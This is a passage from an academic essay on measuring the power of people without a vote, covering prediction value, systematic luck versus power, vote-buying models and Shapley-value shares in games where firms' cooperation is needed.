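The Greens were in opposition with seven seats, yet their vote was the second-best predictor of whether a bill passed, after the Christian Democrats' vote. The Socialists and Verdonk have the same prediction value because they voted the same way every time, which is surprising because the Socialists were left-wing and Verdonk is usually considered right-wing. The votes of the two large governing parties have a correlation of only 0.24. Koster and colleagues say that Dutch governing parties don't always vote together, but it would be worth checking the records for a coding error before drawing conclusions about these parties. Still, the example shows that a party's value as a predictor can differ greatly from its weight in the vote.

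To calculate an outsider's prediction value, an analyst needs a record of where the outsider stood before each vote, for instance from public statements. Koster and colleagues prove that adding an overlooked lobbyist to the model leaves everyone else's prediction value unchanged, as long as the analyst already had the right probabilities for how the official voters split.

A high prediction value doesn't show why an outsider's position matches the result. Koster and colleagues imagine a dictator and a second person without a vote, who always take the same position. The second person may copy the dictator or may tell the dictator what to do. In either case, both people have a prediction value of 1. A third possibility is that the outsider has learned to want whatever the council is about to do. Lukes and Haglund discuss people who adjust their wishes to what they think they can get, like the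 fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Such an outsider would have perfect success and a perfect prediction value but no power.

### Benefit as a sign of power

Some sociologists would still count the landowner's steady gains as evidence of power. In *Basics of Studying Power*, Domhoff lists "who benefits" as one of four indicators of power, along with who holds high positions, who wins policy arguments, and who has a reputation for being powerful. He reasons that if everyone in a society wants wealth, health and a long life, the people who have the most of them are probably the powerful ones. He suggests that differences in infant mortality may be the most sensitive indicator of who benefits, because no parents want their child to die.

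Domhoff supports the argument with comparisons between countries. Christopher Hewitt found in 1977 that incomes in Western democracies were more equal where social democrats had won more seats in the legislature since 1945. John Stephens reported in 1979 that, across 18 Western democracies, strong unions and successful social democratic parties were associated with more equal incomes, more progressive taxes and higher welfare spending. If benefits vary with the strength of parties and unions, it seems reasonable to treat those benefits as evidence of power.

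These studies give some support to the indicator for whole classes, though rich and equal societies may differ in other ways. They don't show which of the beneficiaries have power. A retired cleaner in Sweden who never joined a union or voted receives a pension that unions fought for. Her pension may be good evidence that somebody had power, but not that she did. Domhoff acknowledges part of this problem when he warns that benefits may be unintended, or that the powerful may choose to pass some of them down. He finds an analysis most convincing when all four indicators point to the same group.

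The best-known objection came from Nelson Polsby, one of the "pluralists", political scientists who believed that power in American cities was spread among many groups. He argued that showing who gains from the status quo doesn't show that they created it, act to maintain it, or could prevent it from changing. Polsby and other pluralists wanted researchers to study actual decisions and see who prevailed. *Power Structure Research*, on the website Who Rules America?, cites a study of Dallas in which reputations, positions and decisions all led to the same conclusion, and criticizes the pluralists for dismissing Dallas as an unusual Southern city. Even if they were wrong to dismiss it, agreement among those three methods doesn't show whether the fourth, looking at who benefits, is a good measure of power.

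Polsby's objection is sound, but studying decisions doesn't solve the problem if the researcher only counts wins. Such a study would show the landowner as the most successful person in town. Domhoff criticises Robert Dahl, the leading pluralist, for measuring power only by who wins and loses in government decisions, and says that researchers can seldom use this indicator with confidence. He objects to the quality of the evidence, but even a perfect record of wins wouldn't distinguish influence from luck.

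### Systematic luck

Keith Dowding, a political scientist, extended Barry's idea to people whose gains are predictable. He calls them systematically lucky because their place in society brings them what they want even when they do nothing. He concedes that the term may seem odd, and says that by luck he means something closer to fortune or destiny than to simple chance.

Suppose a corporate tax cut is worth £20 million a year to each of ten companies and costs each of a million workers £200 in lost public services. A union campaign could stop it. Joining would take £20 worth of a worker's time and raise the campaign's chance of success by perhaps one in 100,000, which is worth a fifth of a penny to her. She stays at home, as do the others, and the government passes the tax cut without the companies having to lobby for it. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why large groups are prone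 to this problem. We can predict that it will keep happening, so the companies are systematically lucky by Dowding's definition.

Dowding uses the concept to warn against the blame fallacy, the assumption that if some people are powerless, others must be stopping them. In the example, nobody stops the workers. Each makes a sensible choice, but together they lose £200 million a year. He doesn't claim that lucky people have no power. The companies might have been able to defeat the unions in a fight, and they may be holding that power in reserve.

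Lukes and Haglund reject this account. They argue that luck can explain a single piece of good fortune, such as a lottery win, but that chance alone can't plausibly explain outcomes that match the same people's interests year after year. They also think that "luck" explains nothing about power. Calling capitalists lucky leaves out the political choices that gave them more power in some countries than in others. Scandinavia's welfare states show that other choices were possible.

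Part of this disagreement is about the word "luck". Dowding attributes the companies' gains to the workers' difficulty in organising, not to chance. If we replaced "systematic luck" with "predictable benefit without influence", the objection about lotteries would disappear. The landowner's case shows that such a benefit is possible, since his success is predictable and he has no influence.

Lukes and Haglund have a better argument when they ask why the workers find it hard to organise. They point out that US law gives workers weak protection against being fired for forming a union and imposes mild penalties on companies that break it. Mining companies in the South benefited when racist attitudes kept white strikers from joining with black workers. If the ten companies had lobbied for weak labour laws twenty years before their tax cut, the cut would be partly the result of power they had already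 used, which a study of that year alone would miss.

This argument has to be made separately for each company. Suppose one of the ten was founded last year. It gets the same tax cut as the other nine but had nothing to do with the labour laws, so it seems correct to call it lucky. Lukes and Haglund accept that power "always needs to be shown, not assumed", and that a benefit alone doesn't prove it. Dowding asks whether someone deliberately changed other people's incentives, while Lukes and Haglund would also count unintended effects and the results of a failure to act. In their view, an investor who closes a factory has power over the people who work there, even if he has never heard of them. Lukes added in 2021 that power can be most effective when it is least observable. If so, evidence matters more, because someone whose power is perfectly hidden can look like someone who has none.

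Barry also objected to Dowding's use of his idea. In *Capitalists rule ok?* (2002) he argued that any reason to deny that owners of capital have power over governments would be an equally good reason to deny that voters do, or that consumers have power over producers. He repeated the point in a reply to Dowding, *Capitalists Rule. OK?* (2003), and called the limits that such a denial must place on the concept of power "ad hoc and arbitrary". Dowding accepts that voters collectively have power over governments, so he has to explain why capitalists are different.

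Barry's comparison counts against the view that power must be deliberate or coordinated. Shoppers don't coordinate, and few of them intend to ruin a baker, but if they stop liking his bread, he has to change it or close. They have this power because they can stop buying. The landowner has nothing comparable to withhold from the council, so Barry's argument gives us no reason to call him powerful. It does apply to companies whose investment a government needs, because officials may anticipate that the companies could withhold it.

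### Evidence that separates luck from power

When shoppers' tastes change, the bread changes too. We can test any regular winner the same way, by asking whether the outcome changes when his wishes do.

Suppose the landowner sells his land by the river and buys a farm that new flood barriers would put under water. He now opposes the kind of bill he used to favour. If the members had been voting for their own reasons, each will now agree with him with probability 0.2, and his success will drop from 89.6 per cent to 10.4. If they had been following him, they will change sides with him and his success will stay at 89.6 per cent. It takes only a few votes to tell which is true. Getting the outcome he wants on both of the next two bills is about 74 times as probable if the members follow him as if they don't. If they do follow him, he has influence over the outcome, although his ψ is still zero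 because he has no vote.

The test is clearer if the landowner changes his mind because he has sold his land, since the sale affects nobody's interests but his. If he changed it because a new survey showed that barriers make flooding worse, the members might change their minds for the same reason, and it would look as though they had followed him. The members also have to know about his new view, since even people who defer to him can't follow a wish they haven't heard of.

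Wishes like these seldom change. A company will probably always prefer lower taxes, so we have to look at what happens when other people's wishes change. Dowding proposes testing whether capitalists can respond when someone challenges their interests, which they will be able to do if they are powerful but not if they are only lucky. This fits Barry's idea that power is the ability to overcome opposition. The challenge could come from an election that replaces the council's members or from a newly organised union.

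When someone does challenge a company, it can still be hard to tell whether the company had been powerful or lucky. In Gary, Indiana, US Steel polluted the air for years before the city acted, while nearby East Chicago acted much earlier. Dowding attributes the difference to individuals. East Chicago had an unusually able lawyer in public office, while Gary had to wait for a persistent campaigner with a respiratory disease. If one determined person was enough to get controls passed, US Steel had probably been lucky until then. But residents may also have kept quiet because they feared for their jobs, as Lukes and Haglund mention, and in that case the company's position as the town's employer helped protect it. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know what people in Gary expected the company to do, and whether the rules that finally passed cost it much.

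Another approach is to compare what someone wanted with what they got, and use a model to work out what the others would have done without them. Selck and Steunenberg (2004) did this for the European Parliament in *Between Power and Luck*. They measured how close EU laws came to Parliament's position, then asked whether this was due to its own power or to luck, meaning that the other institutions held similar positions. They found that Parliament had been rather influential under co-decision, a procedure in which a law needs its approval, and had also been lucky. The same method could be used for an outsider, but the answer depends on the model, because nobody can observe what the others would have done on their own.

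Some outsiders have never changed their minds or met opposition, so we can't tell from their record whether they could change an outcome. In his 2021 reply to critics, Dowding distinguishes power in use, which we identify by the change it produces, from the power people hold, which we identify by their resources. The landowner may have done nothing so far because he hasn't needed to. If he has plenty of money and the members are short of it, he might be able to change the next vote, even if his past success was pure luck.

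## People without a vote who pay those who have one

An outsider with money can gain influence by buying a member's vote, and the Penrose measure ψ gives the value of that vote to him. Felsenthal and Machover credit this observation to the philosopher Peter Morriss. Suppose an outsider gains £1 million if a bill passes and loses £1 million if it fails, and has no idea how the members will vote. If he buys one member's vote and casts it for the bill, his expected payoff rises by ψ million pounds, so the vote is worth buying at any price below that.

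On the council of three, a bill passes in half of the possible splits, so he expects to break even if he buys no votes. If he buys one vote, the bill fails only when both of the other members vote no, which happens one time in four. His expected gain is then ¾ × £1 million − ¼ × £1 million = £500,000, which is £1 million times a member's ψ of 1/2. With two votes he can always pass the bill, so he expects the full £1 million, and a third vote would add nothing.

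The result holds for any decision rule. ψ is how much more likely a bill is to pass if a member votes yes than if she votes no. She would otherwise have voted each way half the time, so buying her vote raises the bill's chance of passing by ψ/2. The outsider is £2 million better off if the bill passes than if it fails, so her vote is worth £ψ million to him. Only the £2 million difference matters, so a landowner who gains £2 million if the flood barrier goes ahead and loses nothing if it doesn't should also pay up to £500,000 for one vote.

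If the decision must be unanimous, the same landowner should pay up to £250,000 for the first vote, £500,000 for the second and £1 million for the third, because each vote is more useful to him the more votes he already has.

So influence can be worth money to someone who has no vote, even if the bill gives the members nothing to divide. But ψ still isn't a share of a prize, because the £500,000 depends on how much the landowner cares about the bill, and nobody has to give up that amount for him to gain it.

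The value of a vote also depends on what he knows about the members. If each of them agrees with him 80 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, buying one vote raises his chance of success from 89.6 to 96 per cent, which is worth £128,000 to him. If each agrees with him 20 per cent of the time, it raises his chance from 10.4 to 36 per cent, which is worth £512,000. A lucky outsider therefore has much less reason to buy votes or win them by persuasion, with or without an AI system.

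### Three neighbours and a developer

ψ puts a limit on what an outsider should pay, but he may be able to pay far less. Dal Bó (2000), in *Bribing Voters*, describes a developer who wants to buy a green space that belongs to three neighbours and fill it with houses. The neighbours decide by simple majority. Suppose the sale would cost each of them £10,000, after counting the price they receive, and would earn the developer £12,000. Together they would lose £30,000, so all three intend to vote no.

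Before the vote, the developer makes each neighbour the same offer. If her yes vote turns out to be decisive, he will pay her £10,010. If she votes yes and isn't decisive, he will pay her £10. If she votes no, she gets nothing. Here is what one neighbour can expect:

| How the other two vote | If she votes no | If she votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | £0 | £10 |
| One yes, one no | £0 | £10 (she loses £10,000 and receives £10,010) |
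| Both yes | −£10,000 | −£9,990 |

She is £10 better off voting yes whatever the others do. The same is true of the other two, so all three vote yes and the sale goes through. No single vote is decisive, so the developer pays only £30 in total, and the three neighbours together are £29,970 worse off.

If one neighbour had owned the green space alone and faced the same £10,000 loss, the developer would have had to pay her at least £10,000, because she could have prevented the loss by refusing. The decision is cheaper to buy when three neighbours with the same objection vote on it, because each can prevent her loss only if the other two split their votes, and that is the only case in which the developer has promised to compensate her.

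Dal Bó shows that the method works for a committee of any size, under any majority rule short of unanimity. The developer has to make the offer to at least one more member than he needs, but not to everyone. On a committee of nine, he could approach six members and win by six votes to three, or approach all nine and win unanimously. So we can't tell from the size of a majority whether somebody bought it.

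### What the developer needs

The developer must know how each neighbour voted and be able to pay more for a decisive vote than for any other. The published version, Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2007), calls the second ability a key condition.

The neighbours also have to believe him. If exactly two of them voted yes, both would be decisive and he would owe £20,020, which is more than he stands to gain. Dal Bó assumes he would pay, because he will deal with other committees later and wants a reputation for keeping his word. If he makes his offers privately, each neighbour sees only a promise of £10,010 and may believe it. If the offers are public, the neighbours can add them up and may ignore promises he would lose money by keeping.

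That wouldn't protect them from a developer with slightly more to gain. Suppose the sale would earn him £21,000, still well below the £30,000 they would lose. He makes the original offer to two of the neighbours and promises the third £10 for a yes vote, however the others vote. The first two are better off voting yes whatever happens. The third can work this out, so she knows she can't stop the sale and takes the £10. The most the developer could owe is £20,020, which is less than the sale would earn him, so his promises are believable, and he again pays £30.

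Someone buying votes benefits if people think he is rich or has a lot to gain, because they are then more likely to believe the large promises that he doesn't expect to keep paying for. In an ordinary sale, a buyer benefits from hiding how much he wants something.

### How a committee can protect itself

The neighbours might meet before the vote and promise each other that they will vote no. Dal Bó finds that this doesn't help, because each would still be £10 better off if she broke her promise.

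A binding agreement does help. Suppose the neighbours sign a contract under which each one who votes no receives £2,000 from each of the other two. If everyone votes no, the payments cancel out. If everyone votes yes, each neighbour gives up the £4,000 they would have received for voting no, so the developer has to pay all three at least that much. The total is £12,000, his entire gain. If the contract set slightly larger payments, he would abandon the plan. Few committees have contracts like this, but Dal Bó suggests that political parties can have a similar effect by rewarding and punishing their members.

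Other protections change the voting procedure. The table shows roughly what the developer would have to pay to be sure of winning under each, if every neighbour stands to lose £10,000.

| Procedure | Cost to the developer | Is it worth paying to gain £12,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Open vote, with any kind of offer allowed | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Open vote, but payments can depend only on a member's own vote | £20,000 | No |
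| Secret vote | £20,000 | No |
| Members can switch to unanimity if all three agree | £10,000 | Yes |
| Members can switch to unanimity if two agree | £20,000 | No |
| Any one member can impose unanimity | £30,000 | No |

The developer can still pay for votes under a secret ballot. He can promise two neighbours just over £10,000 each if the sale goes through, so that they want it to happen. Machover thought that dividing a prize among the people who voted for it would be impossible to enforce under a secret ballot, but the developer's payments depend only on the result. Secrecy does prevent him from rewarding decisive votes differently, so he has to compensate a majority in full. If he had £25,000 to gain, the sale could still happen even though the neighbours would lose £30,000.

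The rows about unanimity describe a committee that hears the offers and then votes secretly on whether to change its own rule. If the change needs everyone's agreement, the developer can fully compensate one neighbour for blocking it, and then buy the main vote cheaply. Letting any member impose unanimity prevents this, but in a committee with varied opinions it would give every member a veto over every decision.

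Open voting also has advantages if members answer to constituents. Suppose each member is a representative who would lose something worth £2,000 if her constituents saw her vote for the sale. Under an open vote, the developer only has to cover that loss for all three members, which costs him £6,000. Under a secret vote, the constituents see only that the sale passed and replace everyone, so he has to offer two members £12,000 each, or £24,000 in total. Secrecy is the better protection until each member's loss exceeds £20,000. Above that, he has to pay the same under either procedure, and open voting also lets constituents remove the members who sold their votes and keep the others.

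Dal Bó uses this comparison to explain why general elections are secret while legislatures usually vote in public. But he adds that voting in public no longer makes a representative more expensive to buy if a government can make its conditional promises to her whole district, such as a promise of a new road. Her constituents will then forgive her for a vote they would otherwise have punished.

Dal Bó also offers the model as an explanation for the long-standing puzzle of why politicians often sell favours for far less than they are worth to the buyers. The explanation may be right, but low prices alone are weak evidence for it, since other models predict them too. He also acknowledges that offers as intricate as the developer's would be hard to explain to a member quickly and discreetly.

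### When the buyer has to pay

A simpler offer is a fixed payment for a yes vote, whatever anyone else does. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) calculates what it costs to buy a committee this way when the members don't know how strongly their colleagues object. In its three-member example, a bill needs two votes, and each member's loss from it, known only to her, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The buyer wants to be certain of winning, even if the members coordinate on the behaviour that is worst for him.

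If he pays only two members, each knows that the bill will fail without her vote. He has to cover the largest loss either could have, so he pays 1 to each, or 2 in total.

Paying all three is cheaper. Suppose each member votes yes if her loss is below some cutoff *c*. A member is then decisive if exactly one of her two colleagues votes yes, which has a probability of 2*c*(1 − *c*). She weighs the payment *b*, which she gets for certain, against a loss that her vote causes only if it is decisive. A member whose loss is exactly *c* is indifferent when

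*b* = *c* × 2*c*(1 − *c*)

The right side is largest when *c* is 2/3, where it equals 8/27. If the buyer offers each member slightly more than that, no cutoff below 1 can hold, and everyone votes yes. He pays just over 8/9 in total, less than half the price of two votes. The members together lose 1.5 on average, so a buyer who gains 1 will pay to pass a bill that does more harm than good.

Most of the saving comes from uncertainty about members' losses. If everybody knew that each member would lose exactly 1/2, the cheapest way to guarantee a win would be to pay two members 1/2 each, for a total of 1, which matches Dal Bó's figure for payments that depend only on a member's own vote. When losses vary, a buyer who pays only two members has to pay each as if they had the largest possible loss. Paying a third member makes each vote less likely to be decisive, so even a member with a large loss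 will accept a small payment.

The effect is much stronger in a large body. By Louis-Sidois and Musolff's formula, a buyer could secure a simple majority in a chamber of 101 members for just over 4, although the members would lose about 50 in total. In a roll call, where members vote one after another, he would need only about 2, because the early voters accept the money and rely on the later ones to defeat the bill. In the committee of three, however, a roll call raises the cost from 8/9 to 3/2.

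This works only if everyone knows about the offers. If the buyer makes them privately, he can tell a member that he is paying all three and then save money by paying only two. The members realise this and demand 1 each, which brings the total back to 2. Laws against bribery may therefore give some protection even when they fail to prevent it, because they force buyers to act in secret. They give less protection against an offer like the developer's, which makes a yes vote the better choice whatever a member believes about her colleagues.

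*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* connects this to the case of Jimmy Hoffa, the American union leader who tried to bribe a jury. Testimony from a witness named Partin suggests that Hoffa was trying to convince jurors that he had already bought the others.

The buyer in Louis-Sidois and Musolff's model pays more than the buyer in Dal Bó's, but doesn't need to have as much money available. Dal Bó's offers are believable only if the buyer could pay two decisive members in full, which would take 2 in this example. A buyer with only 1 to spend can't do that, but he can afford the 8/9 needed in Louis-Sidois and Musolff's model.

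### Rival buyers

The developer faced no competition. If a conservation charity had been bidding for the same votes, the neighbours might have got a better price. *Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2008) finds that the effect of competition on the price depends on whether a losing bidder has to pay.

In one example, two parties, X and Y, bid for three voters in whole units of money. The first voter prefers X by 3.1 units and the second by 2.1, while the third prefers Y by 5.1. Winning is worth 2.2 to X and 4.2 to Y. The parties take turns bidding and can't withdraw an offer.

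Suppose they can only make campaign promises, which only the winner has to keep. Y promises the second voter 3, enough to outweigh her preference for X. X promises her 1 and wins her back. Y raises its promise to 4, and X raises its own to 2. Y would now have to promise 5, which is more than winning is worth to it, so it gives up. X wins and has to pay the second voter 2, which is almost everything it had to gain.

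Now suppose the parties buy votes outright and have to pay for them even if they lose. Y offers 1 for each of two votes. X could bid higher, but it knows that Y would then raise its offer to 2, which X can't afford to beat. X would pay for a vote and still lose, so it doesn't bid. Y wins and pays 2 in total. If the parties could bid in smaller units of money, Y would pay almost nothing.

So competition helps voters only when buyers aren't afraid to start bidding, and even then most of the money goes to voters near the middle, whose votes cost the least to sway. When votes are for sale outright, the buyer with more to gain wins, however strongly the voters prefer the other buyer. In this example Y's victory produces the larger total gain, but the model doesn't guarantee this.

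Dekel and colleagues assume that voters sell to the higher bidder without considering that their own vote might decide the outcome. This is reasonable for a general election, which they set out to study, but much less so for a council of three. They also assume that the buyers know fairly well what winning is worth to each other. If the buyers didn't, a weaker bidder might enter by mistake and voters could be paid a lot. Legislators who care about how they are seen to vote can also charge more.

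Two observations fit the prediction of low prices. Gary Anderson and Robert Tollison claimed in 1990 that vote buying was widespread in Britain and the United States before the secret ballot, and that the sums were small. Shares with voting rights also tend to cost about the same as shares without them. Buyers do pay a premium for a controlling block, but this is compatible with low prices for single votes. A small shareholder gets little for her vote when she sells it alone, so someone who has gathered enough votes for control can sell them together at a premium and keep the difference.

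### What to record about a bought vote

The decision rule gives every neighbour a ψ of 1/2, before and after the developer's offers. To find out who influenced the sale, an analyst has to ask whose wishes the votes followed. The outcome depended on the developer, because the neighbours would have kept the green space if he had wanted them to. The payment alone doesn't prove this, since he would have had no influence if he had paid three people who already wanted to sell.

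The amount he paid is worth recording, but it is a poor measure of his influence, because the same control over the same decision costs £30 with an open vote and over £20,000 with a secret one. The record should also include what he promised. An offer of £10,010 that he never had to pay decided the vote, but an auditor who searched the neighbours' bank accounts would find only £10 in each and might conclude that nothing important had happened.

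The developer kept £11,970 of his £12,000 gain. If the neighbours had signed their contract with payments of £2,000, he could have bought the same result only by giving up the whole gain, which would have left him with full influence over the decision and no profit. The neighbours would still have lost £18,000 between them, so they should set the payments a little higher and keep the green space. In either case, the Shapley–Shubik index would be a bad guide to who kept the gain. If we treated the £12,000 as a prize for the winning side, the index would give each neighbour £4,000 and the developer nothing, although without him there would have been no £12,000 to divide.

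## People without a vote whose cooperation the prize needs

Leaving people without a vote out of the calculation is a serious omission when the prize can't exist without their cooperation. An extended game models one decision and counts both the voters and these outsiders as players. We can then calculate influence and share of the prize for every player.

### Building an extended game

The first step is to name the prize and estimate its value, which is what people gain by working together, after costs, compared with what they would have had otherwise. The developer's purchase offered no prize to divide, because his £12,000 gain was smaller than the £20,000 that the two neighbours he needed would lose.

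The next step is to list everyone whose consent or work the prize requires. Having a lot at stake doesn't put someone on the list. The landowner behind the flood barrier gains when it goes up, but nobody needs him to do anything, so he is left off. If the barrier had to cross his field and the council couldn't force him to sell, he would be included.

We then write down which groups can produce the prize. This step matters most because here we record whether anyone on the list is replaceable.

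In an invented example, three legislators decide by simple majority whether to automate a government office. Automation would free £60 million, which the people who bring it about can divide among themselves. The legislators would take their share as projects for their districts. The office needs a system that only one firm can supply, and the firm has no vote. So only a group that includes the firm and at least two legislators can produce the prize.

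We measure influence by treating the firm's agreement to supply the system as a yes and its refusal as a no. The legislators can split in eight ways, and in four of these at least two of them vote yes. The firm's decision then determines whether the £60 million appears, so its Penrose measure ψ is 4/8, or 1/2. A legislator is decisive only if the firm agrees and exactly one of the other two legislators votes yes. That happens in two of the eight ways the other three players can split, so each legislator's ψ is 1/4. Each legislator's ψ in the vote itself is still 1/2, but passing the bill frees no money if the firm refuses.

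To find each player's share of the prize, we line up the four players in every possible order. The firm completes a group that can produce the prize if at least two legislators are ahead of it, so it must stand third or fourth. This happens in 12 of the 24 orders, so the firm's share is 1/2. Each of the three legislators completes the group in four of the other 12 orders, so each has a share of 1/6. The firm can therefore expect £30 million and each legislator £10 million.

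It is odd to treat the firm's agreement as a coin flip when the firm wants to make a sale. If the firm agrees nine times in ten, its chance of being decisive is still 0.5, because that depends only on how the legislators vote. Each legislator's chance rises from 0.25 to 0.45.

### A second firm

Suppose a rival can supply an equally good system, so the prize now needs two legislators and either firm. A firm is decisive only if the other firm refuses and at least two legislators vote yes. That happens in 4 of the 16 ways the other four players can choose, so each firm's ψ falls to 1/4. A legislator is decisive when exactly one of the other two votes yes (two ways) and at least one firm agrees (three ways out of four). That happens in 6 of the 16 ways, so each legislator's ψ rises to 3/8.

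In the queue of five, the pivot is a firm exactly when the first two places both go to legislators. This happens with probability 3/5 × 2/4 = 0.30, or in 36 of the 120 orders. Each firm is the pivot in 18 of them, so its share is 0.15. Each legislator is the pivot in 28 of the other 84 orders, for a share of 7/30. Each firm can now expect £9 million and each legislator £14 million.

If the firms merge, or agree that neither will supply without the other's consent, the legislators again face a single indispensable supplier. The firms' joint share rises from 0.30 back to 1/2, a gain of £12 million, and each legislator loses £4 million. The firms' joint influence stays at 1/2, because when exactly two players merge, the merged player's ψ always equals the sum of their separate values. Someone who tracked only the firms' influence would see no reason for them to merge.

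Outsiders don't always gain by acting together. Suppose the prize needs two firms, one to supply the software and another with the only suitable data centre. A legislator is then the pivot only if she stands fourth and another legislator stands last, which happens in 12 of the 120 orders for each of the three legislators. One of the firms is the pivot in the remaining 84 orders, so each firm has a share of 0.35. Separately, the firms can expect £42 million between them, and a merger would cut this to £30 million.

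| Who can supply the system | Each firm's share | Firms' joint share | Each legislator's share | Each firm's ψ | Each legislator's ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Either of two firms | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Two firms, both needed | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

With two firms, each firm's ψ is 1/4 whether it is replaceable or indispensable, but its expected share is more than twice as large when it is indispensable. ψ is the same in both cases because it measures only how often the firm is decisive. A replaceable firm can be decisive only when its rival refuses, and an indispensable firm only when its partner agrees, and each of these happens half the time.

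### Half, everything or nothing

The firm's share of one half is much less secure than its ψ. We can see this by looking for the core, the set of divisions that no group can improve on by itself.

Suppose there is one indispensable firm, which gets £30 million, and each of the three legislators gets £10 million. The firm and two of the legislators, who have £50 million between them, could produce the whole £60 million without the third and divide his £10 million. The same argument applies to any legislator who gets anything, so the only division left gives all £60 million to the firm. No group can improve on that division, because no group can produce anything without the firm, and every group that includes the firm already has the whole prize.

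Montero points out that whenever some players are indispensable, the core leaves nothing for the rest. She also gives a reason to prefer this result to the Shapley value. Each legislator needs the firm, but the firm can do without any one of them, so it seems reasonable that legislators would have to accept less. The Shapley value doesn't reflect this one-sided dependence.

With two interchangeable firms, the core is empty. The first firm and any two legislators can produce the prize, so together they must get all of it, or they would break away. That leaves nothing for the second firm and the third legislator. The same is true of every other group of one firm and two legislators, so everyone would have to get nothing, but the shares must add up to £60 million.

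The nucleolus, the division that makes the largest complaint as small as possible, still exists. It gives each legislator £20 million and the firms nothing. If each firm got £3 million instead, a group of one firm and two legislators would have £39 million rather than £40 million, so its complaint would be larger. By this estimate, the arrival of a rival cuts the firm's share from the whole prize to nothing, compared with a fall from £30 million to £9 million on the Shapley–Shubik index.

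In the core, the single firm gets everything because it can play the legislators off against one another. Suppose instead that all three legislators belong to a disciplined party that bargains as one. The firm and the party then need each other equally, and every division of the prize between them is in the core. The firm's share under the index is still half, but this is now the midpoint of a range from nothing to £60 million. An analyst therefore needs to know whether the legislators can bargain as one before trusting any figure for the firm's share.

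The result also depends on whether the prize loses value with delay. Montero considers a committee of three in which one member is indispensable and needs either of the others, and in which delay doesn't reduce the prize's value. If the indispensable member has any chance of proposing, she can expect the whole prize. No way of assigning the chances to propose gives her the 2/3 that the Shapley–Shubik index does. The same calculation gives our firm the full £60 million. But suppose £1 in the next round is worth 90p now, and the firm makes one proposal in five. It then keeps £42 million when it proposes and accepts £27 million when a legislator does, for an average of £30 million. Bargaining can therefore give the firm half the prize, but only under particular conditions.

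### When one side can manage without the other

A state that can build its own system is in a stronger position even if it never builds one. Suppose the state's system would free £40 million, compared with £60 million for the firm's. We can treat this as two prizes. Any two legislators can produce the first £40 million without the firm, but they need the firm for the other £20 million. The Shapley value divides the £40 million equally among the legislators and gives the firm half of the £20 million. The firm's share drops from £30 million to £10 million, and the legislators' combined share rises from £30 million to £50 million.

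Being able to build a system is therefore worth up to £20 million to them, so that is the most it makes sense to spend on engineers they may never use. If the state's version were as good as the firm's, the firm would get no share of the prize because it would add nothing to it.

Suppose the firm could instead earn £24 million by using the same staff and machines in another country. Cooperation then adds only £36 million, and the firm can expect its £24 million plus half of the £36 million, or £42 million. The legislators get £6 million each.

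If the firm could free the whole £60 million without approval, the legislators would be dummies and the firm's ψ would be 1. In practice, a firm rarely escapes the state's power so completely, because a state that loses this vote may still be able to tax the firm next year or exclude it from other markets. *Structuring Power* (Farrell and Newman, 2015) adds that the alternatives aren't fixed. Regulators can extend their reach to places where a firm might go, and both states and firms can try to rewrite the rules there. In a game extended to include such moves, they change which groups can produce the prize, so they can alter everyone's share before the bargaining starts.

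### Governments and private investment

In the 1970s, the political scientist Charles Lindblom and the sociologist Fred Block made an argument that amounts to an extended game for a whole economy. As Hacker and Pierson (2002) restate it in *Business Power and Social Policy*, private firms decide where and how much to invest, and they invest only if they expect a profit. If investment falls, people lose jobs and blame the government. Officials therefore have a reason to protect profits even if no company asks them to. Lindblom called the market's reaction an "automatic punishing recoil". Researchers call firms' resulting power structural, in contrast to instrumental power, which comes from activities such as lobbying and campaign donations.

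A government usually faces thousands of firms, most of them replaceable, rather than one indispensable supplier. But the firms can act like a single supplier without colluding, because a policy that cuts all their profits gives them all the same reason to invest less. If a policy hurts some firms and helps others, some will invest less and others more, so the investment signal is likely to be mixed, as Hacker and Pierson say.

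Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, tested the argument with a formal model. They concluded that it is false once policies are in place, because the right taxes and transfers can divide consumption between wage earners and owners in almost any way without stopping investment. But it can be true before such a policy takes effect, because owners invest less while they wait for it.

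A tax on the money that owners take out of their companies shows how both can be true. Suppose an owner can take out £100 today or leave it invested and take out £110 next year. If a 50 per cent tax applies in both years, she gets £50 today or £55 next year. Waiting still earns her 10 per cent, so the tax gives her no reason to stop investing. If the government announces today that the tax will start next year, she can have £100 now or £55 later, so she will take the money out now. A government that has to campaign for a tax and then debate it for months is more likely to face such withdrawals than one that could introduce it overnight. The example assumes that she can't move her money somewhere without the tax, but later work on structural power pays a lot of attention to the possibility that owners can.

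Critics of Lindblom observed that market economies have very different policies and that governments often act against the wishes of business. Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, agrees that earlier research struggled to explain why business lost so often if the state depended on it. Hacker and Pierson reply that structural power varies with whether officials believe that firms will invest elsewhere, and that a company that can't move its assets is less of a threat. They add that fear of losing investment can rule out options but doesn't determine which of the remaining ones a government chooses.

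Their evidence comes from the United States before and after the Depression. Until the 1930s, social policy was mainly a matter for the states, and a company could move between states much more easily than it could leave the country. States were quick to adopt laws that employers wanted. When the National Association of Manufacturers surveyed 25,000 employers in 1910, 95 per cent favoured automatic compensation for industrial accidents, and states began to adopt it rapidly that year. Few states adopted laws that threatened to be costly. By 1929 only six had old-age pensions, which reached about 1,000 people nationwide. The Depression then moved policymaking to the federal level, where firms couldn't threaten to leave for another state, and Congress passed the Social Security Act despite opposition from many employers.

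Structural power would produce this pattern, but other causes could produce much of it too. Hacker and Pierson quote a historian who attributes the failure of the pension campaigns to effective opposition inspired by business organisations, which sounds more like instrumental power. The courts also struck down some reforms, and the Depression turned the political climate against business as well as moving decisions to Washington. Hacker and Pierson's most direct evidence for structural power is that state commissions repeatedly cited harm to their state's economy as a reason to postpone reform.

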